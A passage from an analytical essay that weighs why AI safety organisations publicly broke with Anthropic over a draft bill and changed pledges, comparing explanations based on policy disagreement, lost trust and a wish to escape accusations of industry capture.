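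The signatories have interests too. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety advised xAI in 2024. A complaint can be true even if it helps a competitor, so dismissing the statement as serving Anthropic's rivals would be as weak as the critics' argument against safety groups, which relies on the same loose standard.

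### Who stayed away

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has criticised Anthropic, told Gizmodo that he found the statement too strong. Neither Calvin nor Mowshowitz was among the first-day signatories, although both had attacked the draft bill. Calvin had praised parts of the bill and had just had a courteous exchange with Amodei. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may be the best of the companies but still not good enough, a view that is hard to reconcile with a flat denunciation.

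Hendrycks also told Gizmodo that some organisations agreed in private but declined to sign because they feared damaging their relationships or funding. If that's true, it is evidence from a safety advocate of the dependence that critics of safety groups allege. But Hendrycks didn't name the organisations, and as an organiser he has a reason to suggest that his support is wider than it looks. The funding at risk might have come from donors who own Anthropic shares, donors who like the company, or people who dislike public quarrels.

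The evaluators kept working with Anthropic. METR reviewed the company's risk report that autumn and placed staff in its offices, and SecureBio continued to review its work. Continuing this work did not mean they endorsed the draft bill. An evaluator that stopped would lose its access, and the public would lose one of its few outside sources of information about the company. Calvin also remained on speaking terms with Amodei, but he was debating him online, not lobbying with him.

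Fewer groups broke with Anthropic than the November headlines suggested. MIRI and PauseAI had never wanted Anthropic to build the AI systems it was building. The Center for AI Safety's political arm had sponsored the bill that Anthropic worked to soften in 2024. Encode comes closest to being a former ally because of SB 53, but its dispute with Anthropic was over the text of a bill, and it was not among the signatories.

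### Disagreement, distrust or embarrassment?

Disagreement over policy explains the October criticism well. Calvin, Soares and Bores criticised particular provisions, and Bullock, who objected to fewer of them, was milder. Policy differences don't explain the November break well, because people with opposite views on policy signed the same text.

Loss of trust fits the November statement better, since the signatories complained more about changed pledges than about any law. It also explains why Cimino's concessions achieved so little. If the provisions had been the whole problem, a promise to rewrite the worst of them should have eased the objections. The sequence of events also damaged trust. Anthropic gave up its promise to stop alone, argued that only coordinated action would work, and then sent Congress a bill with no mechanism for coordinating the pace of development. It may have needed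 more time, as Cimino said, but it chose to circulate the draft before it was ready to include such a mechanism.

However, some critics already had little trust in Anthropic. In December 2025, before the policy revision, a post described in *What could be more topical on the EAF* argued that Anthropic's governance was weak and that fundraising and competition drove its decisions more than its safety rules did. ControlAI's attack in June also came before the draft bill. For groups like these, the share offering may explain the timing of the statement better than any new disappointment does.

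The wish to escape the capture accusation is the explanation with the least evidence. The timing fits, because critics such as amuse had publicised safety groups' links to Anthropic's investors in September, and calling Anthropic unsafe alongside the founder of the accelerationist movement would have been an effective way to shed the label. But Calvin, Kokotajlo and Peter Wildeford, whom critics had singled out for spreading the news of Coxon's resignation, had the most to gain from signing, and none of them did. They may have disliked the wording, or nobody may have asked them. No signatory appears to have given the accusation as a reason, though people rarely admit to such a motive.

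If the groups broke with Anthropic to escape the accusation that they serve AI developers, the break only partly worked. The Dossier, which opposes AI regulation, began to distinguish "Anthropic loyalists" from a "shutdown faction" that had signed the statement, but it accused both of wanting to take power away from ordinary people. Critics who object to AI regulation itself have little reason to relent when supporters of regulation break with a company.

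These motives can coexist, even in one person. Future events could still help to separate them, because each motive predicts a different reaction.

| Event | If policy was the cause | If lost trust was the cause | If the accusation was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fixes the provisions its critics attacked | They endorse the bill | They demand guarantees that Anthropic can't later withdraw | They support the bill but avoid appearing with Anthropic |
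| OpenAI proposes an identical bill | They are equally harsh | Their reaction depends on how far they trust OpenAI | They are less eager to denounce it publicly |
| Commentators stop linking safety groups to Anthropic | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | They become willing to work with Anthropic again |

Anthropic's promised revision of the draft is the earliest chance to observe one of these. Private records would be more informative. Emails between the organisers and the people they invited would show whether anyone worried about looking like Anthropic's ally, and earlier versions of the statement would show whether it once contained a policy demand that the accelerationists refused to sign. The organisations that Hendrycks said had declined could also explain what they feared losing.
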